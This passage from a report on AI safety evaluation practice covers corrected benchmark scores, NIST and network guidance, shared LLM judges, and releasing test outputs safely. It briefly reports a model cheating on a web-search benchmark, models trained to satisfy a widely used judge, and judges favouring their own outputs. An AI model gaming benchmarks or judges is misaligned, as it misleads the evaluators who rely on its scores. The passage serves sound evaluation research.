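Developers also sometimes correct published results. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that an improved detector found nine more cases of cheating on a web-search benchmark. Anthropic marked the nine stored answers as wrong instead of rerunning the test, and the score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%. This was a capability test, but a safety evaluator who keeps outputs could re-judge them the same way. Anthropic rechecked only its best-scoring single-agent setup, so comparing the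 new score with an unchecked one would be slightly unfair.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a review of model documentation, found the largest gaps in safety-critical fields such as resistance to jailbreaks. It also found information about evaluation under 52 different section names, which makes the documentation harder to search.

### Government institutes and standards bodies

Government guidance is more developed for capability tests than for failure rates. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, but its guide excludes red teaming, agent tests, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and the interpretation of results. Most of its advice also applies to tests for harmful behaviour, but evaluators must work out themselves how to report an adaptive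 search or a tuned scenario.

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, with a section on analysing and reporting results. NIST plans to publish guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later, according to its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In a companion publication on statistics, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmarks may hide assumptions, mix up different notions of performance or misstate the uncertainty. These problems affect safety and capability tests alike.

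Individual institute studies can be better than the general guidance. The UK AI Security Institute's study of 12 prompt factors gave raw counts for each environment, so readers can reweight its failure rates. The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark also reports a baseline alongside its attack success rate.

### Should everyone use the same judge?

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science insists that comparisons always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. If the graders differ, a reader can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or from the scoring. HarmBench and StrongREJECT each come with a fixed grader for this reason. The Network is more flexible about the prompts that models receive, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another.

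But a shared judge can also cause the same mistake in every study that uses it. OpenAI's moderation classifier has no category for misinformation, and 23 of the 35 failures it missed in the data from Wan and colleagues were answers to misinformation requests. If everyone used it, models that wrote fake news would look safe in every study. A shared judge may also favour some models over others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that language-model judges prefer their own outputs.

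Developers may also train models to satisfy a widely used judge, and researchers may choose attacks that exploit its mistakes, so its scores gradually become a worse measure of harm. Yu and colleagues warn that fixed metrics in general can be gamed this way. Keeping the judge secret would make gaming harder, but it would prevent outsiders from inspecting the judge or running it on their own outputs.

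It seems best to use one public judge as the default for comparisons and to have people check its verdicts for every model and attack. A second judge that developers have never seen can show whether scores from the public judge are improving faster than they should. The human labels matter most because any future judge can be compared with them, whereas a judge that relies on a hosted language model may become unavailable when the provider retires that model.

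### Publishing outputs without leaking the test

The strongest argument for releasing everything is that outsiders find mistakes, as they did with the prompts about dating apps. Stored outputs also let later researchers apply a new criterion without paying to rerun an old model, which may no longer exist.

Two serious objections to publishing prompts and outputs are that some outputs contain working instructions for causing harm and that published prompts can end up in training data. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of prompts entering training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST is going further with a testing programme that uses blind data, initially for models that handle both images and text.

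An evaluator can release detailed results without releasing the text of the requests and outputs. For the invented shopping-assistant study, a public file could have 4,000 rows, each with a request number, the kind of fraud, the judge's score and any human label. Readers could then try other cutoffs, recalculate the rate for any number of attempts up to ten, and compute intervals that keep outputs from the same request together. They couldn't apply a new judge or check whether the requests were harmful. To make those checks possible, the evaluator could publish a random sample of the less dangerous requests and give vetted researchers or a government institute access to the rest.

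Private tests need this outside check more than public ones, because without it mislabelled prompts can stay in them for years. The sample has to be drawn at random from the material that is safe to publish. If the evaluator picks the clearest examples, readers will overestimate the quality of the whole set.
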